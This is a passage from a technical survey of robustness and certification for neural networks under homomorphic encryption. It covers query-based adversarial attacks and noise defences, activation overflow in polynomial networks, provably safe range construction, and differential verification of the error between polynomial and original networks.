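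The experiments do not show that private inference lowers robustness. They run the old and new attacks on the same private network, so they show only that one attack is better than the other. Showing lower robustness would require equally well-tuned attacks on a private network and its ordinary counterpart, and neither paper reports how the new attack performs on an ordinary network. The size of the saving in queries is also doubtful. The largest gap in the published averages is between 302 and 202 queries, a factor of 1.5.

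Private networks of this kind are easy to fool, but nobody has shown that they are easier to fool than ordinary networks. Attacks of this type also succeed against ordinary networks most of the time.

### Hiding the attacker's signal in noise

A server that cannot inspect its inputs needs a defence that treats all queries alike. The defence in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds a little Gaussian noise to every input before the model classifies it. Successive queries then carry different noise, so the attacker may misjudge whether the latest change to the input helped. The defence works better when its noise is larger relative to the attacker's steps.

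On private networks it works badly. Untargeted attacks on the private CIFAR-10 network failed only 2% of the time against it. Xue and colleagues blame the activation function. If noise η enters a neuron with pre-activation z, the square turns it into

(z + η)² − z² = 2zη + η².

For z = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the output changes by 0.0125, a quarter of the original noise, and later layers can shrink it further. For z = 1, the same noise roughly doubles, so fading depends on most pre-activations being small. The explanation is also incomplete, because the attacker's changes are squared too and should also fade. Perhaps the averaging inside a convolutional network weakens smooth changes less than independent noise on each pixel.

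Their remedy is to add the noise at the end, to the encrypted scores, which the server can do without decrypting anything. Suppose that the attacker's latest change really moves a score by A, and that the server adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each answer. The attacker compares two answers, so the noise in the difference has variance 2σ². The chance that it reverses the sign of the change is

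P = ½ − ½·erf( |A| / 2σ ),

where erf, the error function, rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows from zero. (The 2022 paper omits the second ½, which would make the probability negative for large changes. The 2026 paper corrects this.)

In the running example, lowering x1 from 0.20 to 0.18 lowers the correct class's logit by 0.02. With σ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the attacker sees the score move the wrong way 44% of the time, which is little better than chance. The attacker would misread the direction of a 0.2 change only 8% of the time.

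The noise rarely changes the prediction an honest client receives. If |A| in the formula stands for the gap between the two highest scores, P is the chance that noise swaps them. For a gap of 0.5, P is about 0.02%, and most of the gaps on CIFAR-10 were larger. The noise that CKKS adds anyway is too small to provide this protection, since the largest cryptographic error that Kern and colleagues measured in their image classifiers was about a thousand times smaller than 0.1.

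Xue and colleagues compared this defence with several others on the private CIFAR-10 network. They also tried training the network with varying amounts of noise so that it would tolerate noise better.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Targeted attacks that fail | Untargeted attacks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input | 72.9% | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Noise on the input, with fine-tuning on noisy images | 73.7% | 56.3% | 10.4% |
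| Training on attacked images | 67.9% | 86.2% | 49.1% |
| Noise on the scores | 74.1% | 88.0% | 56.2% |
| Noise on the scores, with noise in training | 74.6% | 91.9% | 63.4% |

The paper's main claim is that attack success falls by about 91.9%, but that figure is the share of targeted attacks that fail. Their success rate fell from 94.2% to 8.1%, a relative reduction of 91.4%, so the difference is small. Untargeted attacks are more relevant to local robustness, which requires that no other class can win, and 36.6% of them still succeeded within 100 queries.

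### Averaging the noise away

Because the noise has mean zero, a client can send the same input n times and average the answers. This divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n, and the chance of misreading a step becomes ½ − ½·erf(√n·|A| / 2σ). For the 0.02 step above, 100 repetitions reduce this chance from 44% to 8%.

Xue and colleagues tested up to five repetitions while keeping the total number of queries fixed. On CIFAR-10, targeted success rose from 8.1% to 16.5% with three repetitions but fell to 8.0% with five, because repetitions use queries that the attacker could have used for new steps. On the retina images, two repetitions raised targeted success from 11% to 28%.

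Much of the protection here comes from the query limit. Qin and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image in their tests of input noise on ordinary networks. When the attacker repeated each query ten times and averaged the results, the share of Square attacks that failed on CIFAR-10 fell from 30.1% to 12.1%, though a few other attacks gained nothing from averaging. A server can limit the queries from one account, but because the images are encrypted, it cannot tell whether two accounts are working on the same one.

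The 2026 paper proposes two countermeasures. The first is to give the noise a mean of 3 instead of zero. With this change, the failure rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 rose from 83.5% to 90.7%. By the paper's own formula, the change should make no difference, because a constant mean adds the same amount to both answers and cancels when the attacker compares them. The gain may therefore reflect chance or some detail of the implementation. The second countermeasure, adding the noise one layer earlier, raised the failure rate to 85.8% but lowered accuracy by almost four points.

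### Why a failed attack is not a certificate

Noise on the scores makes adversarial inputs harder to find but does not remove them. In the running example, no method can certify a radius of 0.45, because the box contains the point (0.65, −0.05), where the correct logit is 0.6 and the rival's is 0.7. With σ = 0.1, a client who sends this point still gets the wrong decision about three times in four. The client may have found the point without using the noisy service, for instance by attacking a similar model.

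How often a defence stops an attack also depends heavily on the attack. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) independently tested adding Gaussian noise (σ = 1) to the logits of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, allowing up to 1,000 queries per image. The weakest of six attack variants succeeded 12.5% of the time and the strongest 68.6%, so testing only the weakest would have made the defence look much more effective than it was.

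PNet-Attack sets no limit on the total change in advance, so its success rates don't measure robustness within a fixed radius. Its targeted changes on CIFAR-10 had an average l2 length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of 4.87, while Qin and colleagues and Javeri and colleagues cap this length at 1 on the same dataset. If the pixel scales match, the average is well above the usual limit and far above the length of a 1/255 change in every pixel value, which is only 0.22. PNet-Attack could therefore succeed most of the time against a network that is certifiably robust at 1/255 on every test image. Random noise can support a proof of robustness, but only with a different procedure, which a later section describes.

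### What independent tests exist

The closest thing to an outside check is *Linearizing Models for Efficient yet Robust Private Inference* (Sarkar, Kundu and Beerel, 2024). To speed up private inference, designers sometimes remove most of a network's ReLUs and let those values pass through unchanged. Sarkar and colleagues attacked unencrypted networks of this type with full access to the weights. A client would not normally have that access, but could gain it through Lehmkuhl and colleagues' extraction attack.

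The training method affected the robustness of these CIFAR-10 networks much more than the number of ReLUs did. With standard training, a network with all 557,000 ReLUs classified 0.01% of attacked images correctly, and one with 50,000 classified 0.58% correctly. When the training included attacked images, the figures were 51.2% and 45.0%.

This is only indirect evidence about polynomial networks, because removing a ReLU leaves a linear function, which cannot overflow the way a polynomial can. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to compare how a ReLU network and its polynomial replacement perform under strong attacks. Recent attacks on polynomial networks have instead searched for inputs that cause overflow.

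## Inputs that push a polynomial activation out of its range

A polynomial that follows the ReLU closely on one interval must diverge from it elsewhere. For positive z, the ReLU equals z. The difference between a polynomial and z is also a polynomial, which grows without limit in magnitude unless it is constant. Only polynomials of the form z + c therefore stay near the ReLU for large positive z, but they fall without limit as z becomes more negative, while the ReLU stays at zero. The same argument applies to the GELU, which approaches the same two lines.

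In a deep network the divergence compounds, because each layer feeds the next. Applying the ReLU to 3 repeatedly returns 3 every time. The running example's polynomial, p(z) = z²/2 + z/2 + 1/16, which fits the ReLU on [−1, 1], gives

3 → 6.06 → 21.5 → 241 → 29,232.

Once the values are large, each step roughly squares the last one and halves it, so the number of digits almost doubles per layer.

A higher degree improves the fit inside the interval but makes the divergence outside it much worse. At z = 1.5, p is off by 0.44. *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption* (Woo, Ryu and Kim, 2026) fits the ReLU on the same interval with a degree-14 polynomial, which is off by about 4,090 at the same point.

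A single layer is enough to change a decision. In the running example, the input (−1, 2) has pre-activations 1 and −3. The ReLU network's logits are 1 and 0, so it picks the correct class by a margin of 1. With p in place of ReLU, the logits are 1.06 and 3.06, so the network picks the wrong class by a margin of 2.

### Two kinds of overflow

An overflow event occurs when a pre-activation leaves its polynomial's interval, and it would happen even without encryption. A plaintext overflow occurs when an integer in the encoded message, which CKKS encryption stores modulo Q, reaches Q/2 in absolute value and wraps around.

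Suppose that the toy version of CKKS, with a scaling factor of 1,000, works modulo 1,000,000. It can then hold values between −500 and 500. The first four values in the sequence above fit. The fifth, 29,232, becomes 29,231,961 after scaling, wraps around to 231,961, and decrypts as about 232. This result is too small by a factor of more than 100, but the error can't be detected from the number alone. In real CKKS, the integers that wrap are the coefficients of the encoded polynomial. Each coefficient mixes all the numbers packed into the ciphertext, so an out-of-range value from one neuron can corrupt the other values too.

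Kern and colleagues point out that an overflow event need not cause a plaintext overflow, because the modulus may have room for a pre-activation that is only slightly out of range, though larger violations can exceed that room. The server detects neither problem because it handles only ciphertexts and always returns a result. The client could first notice either problem after decrypting that result.

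### How designers choose the range

A designer has to choose each polynomial's interval before any encrypted input arrives. The most common method is to run the network on a dataset, record the smallest and largest pre-activations in each layer, and fit the polynomial to that range. The framework in *Orion* (2023) automates this by running the whole training set through the network and inserting multiplications that shrink each layer's values into [−1, 1]. Li and colleagues list five encrypted systems, including their own, that fit the ReLU on this interval with polynomials of degree 2 to 59.

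Sampling a dataset guarantees nothing about inputs outside it, so designers add a safety factor. According to Kern and colleagues, Orion's designers double the sampled range, while others use one large interval [−c, c] throughout. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) multiply the sampled extremes by 1.2 in Themis, their system for running the language model Llama 3 under CKKS. They measured how large the inputs to the model's activations get on two collections of text and found no overall difference, although some layers deviated. They acknowledge that calibration does not guarantee that every input stays in range.

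A statistical model can also supply the range. Woo and colleagues consider an encrypted ResNet-20 that evaluates about 1.88 billion activations when it classifies the CIFAR-10 test set, and they allow an expected 0.001 range violations in total. If the pre-activations follow a Laplace distribution, which has fairly heavy tails, the range has to extend 20 standard deviations in each direction. This figure depends on the assumed distribution, and the pre-activations produced by an attacker's inputs need not follow it.

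A wider interval keeps more inputs in range but makes the approximation less accurate. Woo and colleagues prove that for the ReLU and a fixed degree, the smallest achievable worst-case error is proportional to the interval's width. In the running example, doubling the interval to [−2, 2] doubles the error limit from 1/16 to 1/8 per logit, and from 0.125 to 0.25 for the margin. The new margin limit exceeds the original network's minimum margin of 0.20, so the certificate no longer transfers to the private network. A higher degree can compensate, but it needs more multiplications. Fan and colleagues use a standard bound in which the degree that suffices for a given error grows in proportion to the interval's length.

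Designers sometimes give up a provable range because covering it would require a higher-degree polynomial. For example, the softmax, which turns a language model's attention scores into weights, includes a sum that always lies between 1/n and n for n scores. Fan and colleagues instead use the narrower range they measured on sample text, multiplied by a safety factor.

Designers also shrink the ranges. In language models, a few coordinates often hold much larger values than the rest, and these outliers determine the interval for all of them. Multiplying by a suitable orthogonal matrix spreads an outlier across several coordinates. For example, it can turn (10, 0, 0, 0) into (5, 5, 5, 5), which halves the largest value. Designers merge the matrix into the neighbouring weights in advance, so it adds no encrypted operations.

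Woo and colleagues instead clip values before they reach the polynomial. Exact clipping is not a polynomial operation, but the cubic x − 4x³/27 approximates it on [−2.5, 2.5], mapping every value there into [−1, 1]. Applying a stretched copy of the cubic first extends the interval to [−6.25, 6.25], and each further copy widens it by another factor of 2.5. With two stages, the value 3 becomes 0.41, and p then returns 0.35 instead of 6.06. The ReLU would return 3, so the output is still wrong, but the error no longer compounds.

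In their simulations with normally distributed pre-activations, a degree-15 fit to the ReLU had a mean squared error of 0.0165 with a fixed interval of 20 standard deviations and 0.0015 with clipping. However, each stage uses up two CKKS levels, and the cubic slightly distorts values that were already in range. The polynomial still diverges beyond the outermost interval.

### Training a network to stay in range

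The problem first appeared as a training failure. In *Sisyphus*, Garimella, Jha and Reagen (2021) tried several retraining strategies for replacing every ReLU in deep networks with a low-degree polynomial. With all of them, values drifted out of the polynomials' stable region and then grew exponentially, which they call the escaping activation problem. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023) reports that the *Sisyphus* approach could not overcome this in models with more than 11 layers.

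Later methods penalise large pre-activations during training. In *Training Large Scale Polynomial CNNs for E2E Inference over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023), Baruch, Drucker and colleagues add a "range loss", typically based on the largest absolute pre-activation in each layer. They fine-tune an ordinary network with this penalty until the ranges are small. They then estimate each layer's range from training images they had set aside, fit a separate polynomial to each layer, and fine-tune again. This allowed them to train polynomial versions of networks as deep as ResNet-152. *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) applies the same loss to transformers and adds a penalty for their normalisation layers.

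Al Hossain and Rahman (2025), in *A Training Framework for Optimal and Stable Training of Polynomial Neural Networks*, fix the interval [−B, B] in advance and make the penalty exponential. A pre-activation z contributes

e^max(|z| − αB, 0) − 1,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how far inside the boundary the penalty begins. For polynomials of degree 8 they use B = 35 and α = 0.5, so the penalty begins at 17.5. A pre-activation of 18.5 contributes 1.7, and one of 22.5 contributes 147. Such steep penalties produce very large gradients, which can themselves derail training, so they also cap the gradients of most parameters. On CIFAR-10, their networks reached 89% accuracy with degree 2 and 91% with degrees 4 and 8, compared with 91% for the ReLU version. The choice of B is delicate: if it is too small, training becomes unstable, and if it is too large, accuracy can drop sharply.

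These methods make it practical to train deep polynomial networks and probably make overflow rarer. But they apply their penalty only to the training data, so a new input can still push an activation out of its range.

### How often overflow happens

Kern and colleagues tested this on networks with GELU activations whose ranges they had sampled in the usual way. They took ordinary inputs and searched for realistic changes that would cause an overflow event. For images, these were small rotations, shifts and added noise, and for credit applications, they were changes to individual features. The search uses gradients to push the pre-activations as far as possible from the middle of their ranges. It uses the original network because optimising directly on the polynomial one is numerically unstable. The original is a good guide because the two networks behave almost identically until a pre-activation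 leaves its range.

The experiments used test data that differed from the data used to sample the ranges. The digit classifier's ranges were sampled on MNIST, and it was tested on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. The image classifiers' ranges were sampled on CIFAR-10, and they were tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs.

| Network | Perturbations allowed | Overflow without perturbation | Overflow with perturbation |
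|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 15% of each feature's range | 0% | 0.05% |
| Digits | Rotation of 23°, shift of 20%, noise of 5/255 | 5.18% | 12.30% |
| Photographs, smaller network | Rotation of 17°, noise of 15/255 | 0% | 0.10% |
| Photographs, larger network | Rotation of 17°, noise of 15/255 | 0% | 46.70% |

The 5.18% figure is arguably the most worrying because it involves no attack. An honest user who submits a digit written or scanned a little differently from the training data has about a one in twenty chance of causing an overflow. Kern and colleagues treat overflow as a failure of availability, in which the input stays secret but the user gets no usable answer.

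The 46.7% figure does not mean that nearly half of all images have an overflow within a small ball around them, because a rotation of 17° combined with noise of 15/255 is a much larger change than verifiers usually consider. The noise alone is fifteen times the radius of 1/255 in VNN-COMP's transformer benchmark. The difference between the two image classifiers is also striking, but with only two networks, it is hard to tell how much of it is due to size.

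Kern and colleagues infer that the larger classifier's accuracy under encryption can be at most 53.3% on these perturbed images, assuming that every overflow ruins the output. They checked this assumption by running a subset of the MNIST inputs under actual encryption, where every overflow caused arithmetic errors, but they report no such check for the photographs. They also conclude that widening the sampled ranges does not prevent every overflow. However, their account of the test gives no widening factor, so a design with doubled ranges might do considerably better than these numbers.

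A local robustness certificate for the original network cannot transfer to a private version that might overflow inside the ball, because the polynomials' error bounds do not hold for inputs that cause overflow.

### Building a network that cannot overflow

Kern and colleagues' remedy is to prove the ranges instead of sampling them. The construction starts from a trained network and a set of allowed inputs, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. It then goes through the network once, from the first layer to the last, and does the same four things at each activation layer:

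1. A verifier computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for every pre-activation, over all allowed inputs.
2. The Remez algorithm fits a polynomial to the activation function on that range.
3. A separate calculation bounds the largest error ε of the polynomial on the range.
4. The error ε becomes part of the range problem for the next layer.

The last step is necessary because the polynomial network can leave a range that the original network never leaves. The running example shows this if the box around x0 is the whole set of allowed inputs and we add a second layer with one neuron whose pre-activation is the margin. In the ReLU network, the margin lies between 0.2 and 1.0. With p in the first layer, the margin equals x2·(2·x1 + 1), which reaches 1.08 at the corner (0.4, 0.6). A designer who computed the second layer's range from the original network would get it wrong, even with an exact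 calculation. Kern and colleagues note that designers often estimate ranges on the original network because it is easier.

Carrying the error forward fixes this. Each first-layer output may be off by up to 1/16, so the margin may be off by up to 0.125. The proven range for the second layer becomes [0.075, 1.125], which contains 1.08.

In general, the verifier doesn't analyse the polynomials at all. It analyses the original network with an unknown error added to each activation:

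output = σ(pre-activation) + δ, with |δ| ≤ ε,

where σ is the ReLU or the GELU. Existing verifiers can handle this problem, because it contains only ordinary activation functions and bounded errors. Kern and colleagues use α-CROWN, the linear-bound method in α,β-CROWN. Two earlier methods, LiGAR and ZonoPoly, also prove ranges, but they work only for ReLU networks, and their developers did not show that the results carry over to a working CKKS program.

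The Remez algorithm looks for the polynomial of degree n with the smallest worst-case error. For that polynomial, the error reaches its maximum size with alternating signs at n + 2 or more points, as it does for p. The algorithm starts with a guess at these points and solves a system of linear equations for the polynomial whose errors there are equal in size and alternate in sign. It then finds where that polynomial's error peaks, moves the points there, and repeats until the peaks are equal in size.

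The proof needs only the bound ε, so the polynomial doesn't have to be the best possible. For the ReLU, the error is a polynomial on each side of zero, so its extremes lie at the ends of each piece or where its derivative is zero. In the running example, the error for z ≥ 0 has the derivative z − 1/2, so its extremes can only be at 0, 1/2 or 1. At high degrees, the computer finds the zeros of the derivative by computing the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the derivative's coefficients.

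The GELU is not piecewise polynomial, so Kern and colleagues first approximate it with six polynomials of degree 15 and a straight line at each end. They prove that this piecewise approximation stays within 10^−10 of the GELU everywhere. To bound the fitted polynomial's distance from the GELU, they bound its distance from the piecewise approximation and add 10^−10. The piecewise approximation only has to be built once and can be reused for every network.

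They also fit a separate polynomial to each neuron, whereas designers usually use one for a whole layer. Some neurons have much narrower ranges than others, and a narrower range allows a better fit. In the running example, x1 + x2 is never negative in the box, so the line z would reproduce its ReLU exactly. Under CKKS, evaluating separate polynomials takes about as much computation as evaluating a shared one if they all have the same degree, because one ciphertext operation can apply a different coefficient to each packed number.

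### Why the guarantee covers every allowed input

The soundness theorem states that for any network and any set of allowed inputs, this construction produces a polynomial network in which no allowed input causes an overflow event. The proof goes layer by layer.

No activation function comes before the first layer's pre-activations, so they are the same in both networks, and the verifier's limits apply to both. Suppose the polynomial network stays within its proven ranges up to some layer, for every allowed input. Each polynomial's output up to that layer then differs from what σ would give for the same pre-activation by at most ε. The verifier covers this difference as one of the possible values of δ, so the polynomial network's next pre-activation also lies within the verifier's limits. The same step then applies to the layer after that.

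The argument applies to any image whose pixel values are between 0 and 1, whatever dataset it comes from and however likely it is. This includes adversarial and meaningless images, and USPS digits as well as MNIST digits. The verifier must be sound, but it doesn't have to be complete or even precise, because loose limits only make the ranges wider.

The set of allowed inputs matters more under encryption because the server cannot see when an input falls outside it. For example, the theorem does not apply if a client encrypts a pixel value of 300. The theorem also covers the polynomial network only without encryption noise, and this noise could push a pre-activation just past the end of its range. If the size of the noise is known, making every range slightly wider should prevent this.

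### What the guarantee costs

None of the certified networks overflowed in Kern and colleagues' tests, as the theorem predicts. Accuracy on the original test data was the same as with sampled ranges for the credit-risk network (71.86%) and the digit classifier (97.80%), and almost the same for the smaller image classifier (69.50% instead of 69.54%). For the larger image classifier, it fell from 77.28% to 75.13%. Losing about two percentage points seems worthwhile to eliminate a failure that the search could trigger on almost half the images, at least where users' data may differ from the training data.

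The 75.13% accuracy required polynomials of degree 247. With degree 119, the same network's accuracy was 65.20%, though one encrypted inference took 167 seconds instead of 191. The proven ranges of a large network are wide, and a polynomial of moderate degree cannot approximate the GELU well enough over them.

This problem gets worse with depth. The verifier's bounds are looser than the true ranges, looser bounds lead to larger polynomial errors, and both carry over into the next layer. Kern and colleagues trained all but the smallest of their networks with a penalty on large weights to keep the ranges tight. Their largest network has about 10,300 neurons, and they expect loose bounds and lower accuracy on the much deeper networks used in modern image classification. Sampling, by contrast, scales to language models with 8 billion parameters.

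Deeper networks would also need bootstrapping, which the construction does not yet include. According to *Orion*, high-precision bootstrapping requires inputs in [−1, 1]. A certified design would therefore also have to prove that bootstrapping inputs stay in range, and account for the error that bootstrapping adds.

Kern and colleagues also assume in their proof that the computed eigenvalues are correct, although floating-point arithmetic can introduce errors. If an eigenvalue were inaccurate enough that the method missed one of the error's peaks, ε would be too small, and the ranges in all later layers could be too narrow. Nothing suggests that this happened in their experiments, and tools that compute eigenvalues with guaranteed error limits could probably remove the need for this assumption. In practice, the fitted polynomials also sometimes have badly scaled coefficients, which reduces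 the precision of the encrypted calculation even when every value stays in range.

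## Bounding the difference between the original and the polynomial network

The certified construction keeps every pre-activation inside its polynomial's interval, so each polynomial stays within a known error of the activation function it replaces. A robustness certificate, however, concerns the logits. A certificate for the original network transfers to the polynomial network if its margin exceeds 2E, where E is the largest difference between the two networks in any logit. Computing E is a separate verification problem, because the errors of hundreds of neurons pass through several layers of weights before they reach the logits. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and Janzen, 2025) notes that for two ReLU networks, deciding whether the outputs always differ by less than a given amount is coNP-complete. In practice, verifiers compute an upper bound on E, and the methods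 differ mainly in how loose that bound is.

### Why subtracting two ranges fails

Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the results can overestimate the difference between the networks, because it ignores that both receive the same input. In the running example, with the box of radius 0.2, the original margin lies between 0.2 and 1.0, and the polynomial network's margin lies between 0.2 and 1.08. Subtracting these ranges gives a difference (polynomial minus original) between −0.8 and 0.88, but the actual difference always lies between −0.125 and 0.08. A more precise verifier would not help, because both ranges are already exact. Even for two identical copies of a network, whose outputs never differ, this approach gives a bound as wide as the output range.

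A verifier can instead join the two networks into one that runs both on the same input and subtracts their outputs. Ordinary tools such as α,β-CROWN accept this combined network. However, the verifier still approximates the activations of each half separately, so the approximation errors do not cancel in the subtraction, and they accumulate with depth.

### Propagating the difference itself

Differential verification, which Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced for ReLU networks in 2020, computes bounds on the difference at every layer and passes them on to the next. Let y be the outputs of one layer in the polynomial network, y′ the outputs of the same layer in the original, and Δ = y − y′. If the next layer has weights W and biases b in the polynomial network, and W′ and b′ in the original, its pre-activations differ by

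(W·y + b) − (W′·y′ + b′) = W·Δ + (W − W′)·y′ + (b − b′).

If the designer replaces only the activation functions, the weights and biases stay the same, so the last two terms are zero. The layer then maps Δ to W·Δ, and new differences can arise only at the activations.

Suppose that a neuron has pre-activation z in the polynomial network and z − d in the original. With p for the polynomial and σ for the original activation, the outputs differ by

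p(z) − σ(z − d) = [p(z) − σ(z)] + [σ(z) − σ(z − d)].

The first bracket is the polynomial's own error, which the certified construction bounds by ε. The second is the change in the original activation's output when earlier layers shift its input by d. For a ReLU, this change lies between 0 and d. It equals d if both pre-activations are positive and 0 if both are negative.

In the running example, the first layer's pre-activations are the same in both networks, so d = 0 and the second bracket vanishes. That leaves the earlier limit of 0.125 on the difference in margin, which is the smallest possible because the true difference reaches −0.125.

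### Zonotopes

Storing each difference as an interval would lose information about how the differences depend on each other. Suppose two neurons are off by d1 and d2, each at most 1/16 in size, and later layers compute d1 + d2 and d1 − d2, then add the results. The total is 2·d1, which is at most 1/8 in size. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1/4 because it ignores that the sum and the difference both depend on d1 and d2.

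A zonotope keeps these connections. It writes every quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. In the running example, the box becomes

x1 = 0.2 + 0.2·s1 and x2 = 0.4 + 0.2·s2,

and the pre-activations follow by ordinary algebra:

x1 + x2 = 0.6 + 0.2·s1 + 0.2·s2,
x1 − x2 = −0.2 + 0.2·s1 − 0.2·s2.

The range of such an expression is its centre plus or minus the sum of the weights' absolute values, which gives [0.2, 1.0] and [−0.6, 0.2], as before. Linear layers cause no loss at all. The loss comes from unstable ReLUs, which the verifier encloses between two parallel lines. For the second neuron, these lines have the slope 0.25, and a new symbol, s3, covers the gap between them:

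ReLU(x1 − x2) = 0.25·(x1 − x2) + 0.075 + 0.075·s3.

The margin is then 0.575 + 0.15·s1 + 0.25·s2 − 0.075·s3. Its minimum is 0.10, the same bound that linear bound propagation gave.

The polynomial network can be written as the original with an unknown error of up to 1/16 added to each activation. Its margin has the same form, but with its own symbol s4 in place of s3, plus the two errors. Subtracting one margin from the other cancels s1 and s2, because both networks receive the same input, but leaves s3 and s4, which contribute 0.075 each. Adding the two errors bounds the difference by 0.15 + 0.125 = 0.275. Propagating the difference avoids the s3 and s4 terms.

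| Method | Limit on the size of the margin's difference |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the two exact ranges | 0.88 |
| Subtracting two zonotopes with shared inputs | 0.275 |
| Propagating the difference | 0.125 |

VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, simultaneously propagates a zonotope for each network and a third for their difference. They tested it on networks before and after pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller. On one set of MNIST problems, it certified about 15 times as many cases with the difference zonotope as without it. On the same kind of problem, it proved 352 bounds, while α,β-CROWN proved 175. The advantage can shrink when the two networks' weights differ more, so a polynomial network is a favourable case because it has the same weights as the original.

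Two networks with nearly equal outputs can still choose different classes, because a tiny change can swap the top two logits when they are close. Teuber and colleagues found pairs of networks that satisfied a tight bound on the difference but did not always choose the same class. They also found that propagating the difference does not help to prove directly that two networks always agree, but does help to prove that the new network chooses the same class whenever the original is confident. The transfer condition has this second form, since it requires a margin above 2E from the original network and only a positive margin from the private version.

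### Dividing an error budget among neurons

In research on polynomial networks, *Precise Approximation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2021) defines an error propagation function for each block of a network, which gives the largest output error that a given input error can cause. Chaining these functions bounds the error of the whole network. Manino, Magri and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certified Private Inference on Neural Networks via Lipschitz-Guided Abstraction Refinement* that this analysis came without an algorithm for computing the bound, and they propose one called LiGAR.

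LiGAR takes a fully connected ReLU network, a finite set of inputs with an l-infinity ball around each, and a limit on the output error. It sets an error bound for each neuron's polynomial so that the output error stays within the limit and the polynomials' total degree is as low as possible.

LiGAR introduced the device of adding an unknown, bounded error to each activation of the original network. A forward pass computes each pre-activation's range over all inputs and errors. A backward pass then estimates a Lipschitz constant L for each neuron, which is the largest change in any output per unit of change in that neuron's error. If neuron i's error is at most ε_i, the output error is at most

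L_1·ε_1 + L_2·ε_2 + … ,

and this sum must not exceed the budget.

The cost of a small error is a high degree. For a ReLU on a range [l, u] that contains zero, LiGAR uses the estimate

degree ≈ C/ε, with C = −l·u / (2·(u − l)).

For the neuron x1 − x2 in the running example, C is 0.075. Minimising the total degree within the budget gives each neuron an error proportional to √(C/L), unless a cap on that neuron's error applies.

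For example, two neurons could both have C = 0.075, with Lipschitz constants of 1 and 4 and a shared budget of 0.03. Allowing each an error of 0.006 would use up the budget and require degree 13 for each, or 26 in total. LiGAR allows the first an error of 0.01 and the more influential second one 0.005. This also uses up the budget but needs only degrees 8 and 15, or 23 in total.

The ranges and Lipschitz constants depend on errors that LiGAR has not yet chosen, so it starts with a loose limit for every neuron, divides the budget, tightens the limits and repeats. This took 20 to 30 rounds in the experiments.

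Manino and colleagues tested LiGAR on an MNIST classifier with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, using balls around 1,000 training images and an output error budget of 0.01. Test accuracy stayed at 96.9%. With balls of radius 0.1, the largest output error they observed was 0.00013, about 1/77 of the budget. They regard such conservatism as a major obstacle to using worst-case methods for private inference.

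In this test, Manino and colleagues added errors to the network's activations instead of replacing them with polynomials, because the available software for fitting polynomials became numerically unstable at high degrees. The degrees needed would also have been impractical. The allotted errors in their plots range roughly from 10^−11 to 10^−5. By LiGAR's estimate, a neuron with C = 0.075 needs a polynomial of degree 7,500 to achieve an error of 10^−5, while the highest degree that Kern and colleagues used in their encrypted networks was 247.

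Part of the looseness comes from adding up Lipschitz constants. Each constant describes the worst input for one neuron, and different neurons may have different worst inputs. Adding them also treats every error as pushing the output in the same direction, whereas a zonotope lets errors cancel.

### From error budgets to actual polynomials

*Certified Error Analysis of Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Networks* (Kern, Manino and Sinz, 2025) presents ZonoPoly, which reverses the procedure. The designer chooses the polynomial degree, and ZonoPoly computes the coefficients and then proves a bound on how far the polynomial network's output can differ from the original's. Given a fully connected ReLU network and a set of allowed inputs, it propagates zonotopes to find the pre-activation ranges and computes the bound with an extension of VeryDiff.

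Its test networks included a credit-risk model and MNIST classifiers. Training with an L1 penalty, which discourages large weights and so keeps the proven ranges tight, significantly reduced the approximation error. Smaller weights also amplify earlier errors less, because if each input to a neuron with weights w1, w2, … changes by at most d, the neuron's weighted sum changes by at most (|w1| + |w2| + …)·d.

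Kern and colleagues, whose 2026 framework builds on ZonoPoly, say that it gives tighter bounds than LiGAR but that its zonotopes produce looser ranges than the best verifiers can compute. Their framework takes its ranges from α-CROWN instead. On the MNIST classifier with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, the switch made the verified error only about 1.2 times smaller. Changing the activation function made a far larger difference.

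### Comparing a polynomial with a smooth activation

ZonoPoly's calculation works only for the ReLU, while existing differential methods for smooth functions assume that both networks use the same activation. Kern and colleagues address both limitations with the two-bracket split above. One bracket is the polynomial's error, which is at most ε. To bound the other, they need only the maximum steepness of σ.

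If the slope of σ lies between a and b over the relevant range, then σ(z) − σ(z − d) equals d times some number between a and b. Suppose d lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If the slope lies between 0 and 1, the difference after the activation is within 0.05 of 0.5·d. If the slope lies between 0.9 and 1, the difference is within 0.005 of 0.95·d, a band one tenth as wide. Widening the band by ε on each side gives a guaranteed bound on the difference between the polynomial's output and σ's. The zonotope then keeps the multiple of d with all its symbols and adds one new symbol for the width of the band.

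The slope of the GELU stays between about −0.13 and 1.13, so one GELU can enlarge an existing difference by at most about 13%. The slope varies much less within a narrow range of pre-activations, so the tighter ranges from α-CROWN help. Kern and colleagues use them at this stage too, keeping the tighter of the α-CROWN and zonotope limits for each neuron.

The framework also handles convolutional layers, which ZonoPoly does not. Kern and colleagues tested it on networks with between 64 and 10,300 neurons. The networks included the classifiers from their overflow experiments, a model that forecasts electricity demand, models that predict where a database stores an entry, and the Collins networks, which predict the remaining life of aircraft parts.

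In a separate comparison, fitting one polynomial per neuron instead of one per layer made the verified error at least 4.7 times smaller at high degrees on a Collins network, and at least 18 times smaller at degree 100 on the MNIST classifier. It also makes design slower, because the Remez algorithm has to run for every neuron.

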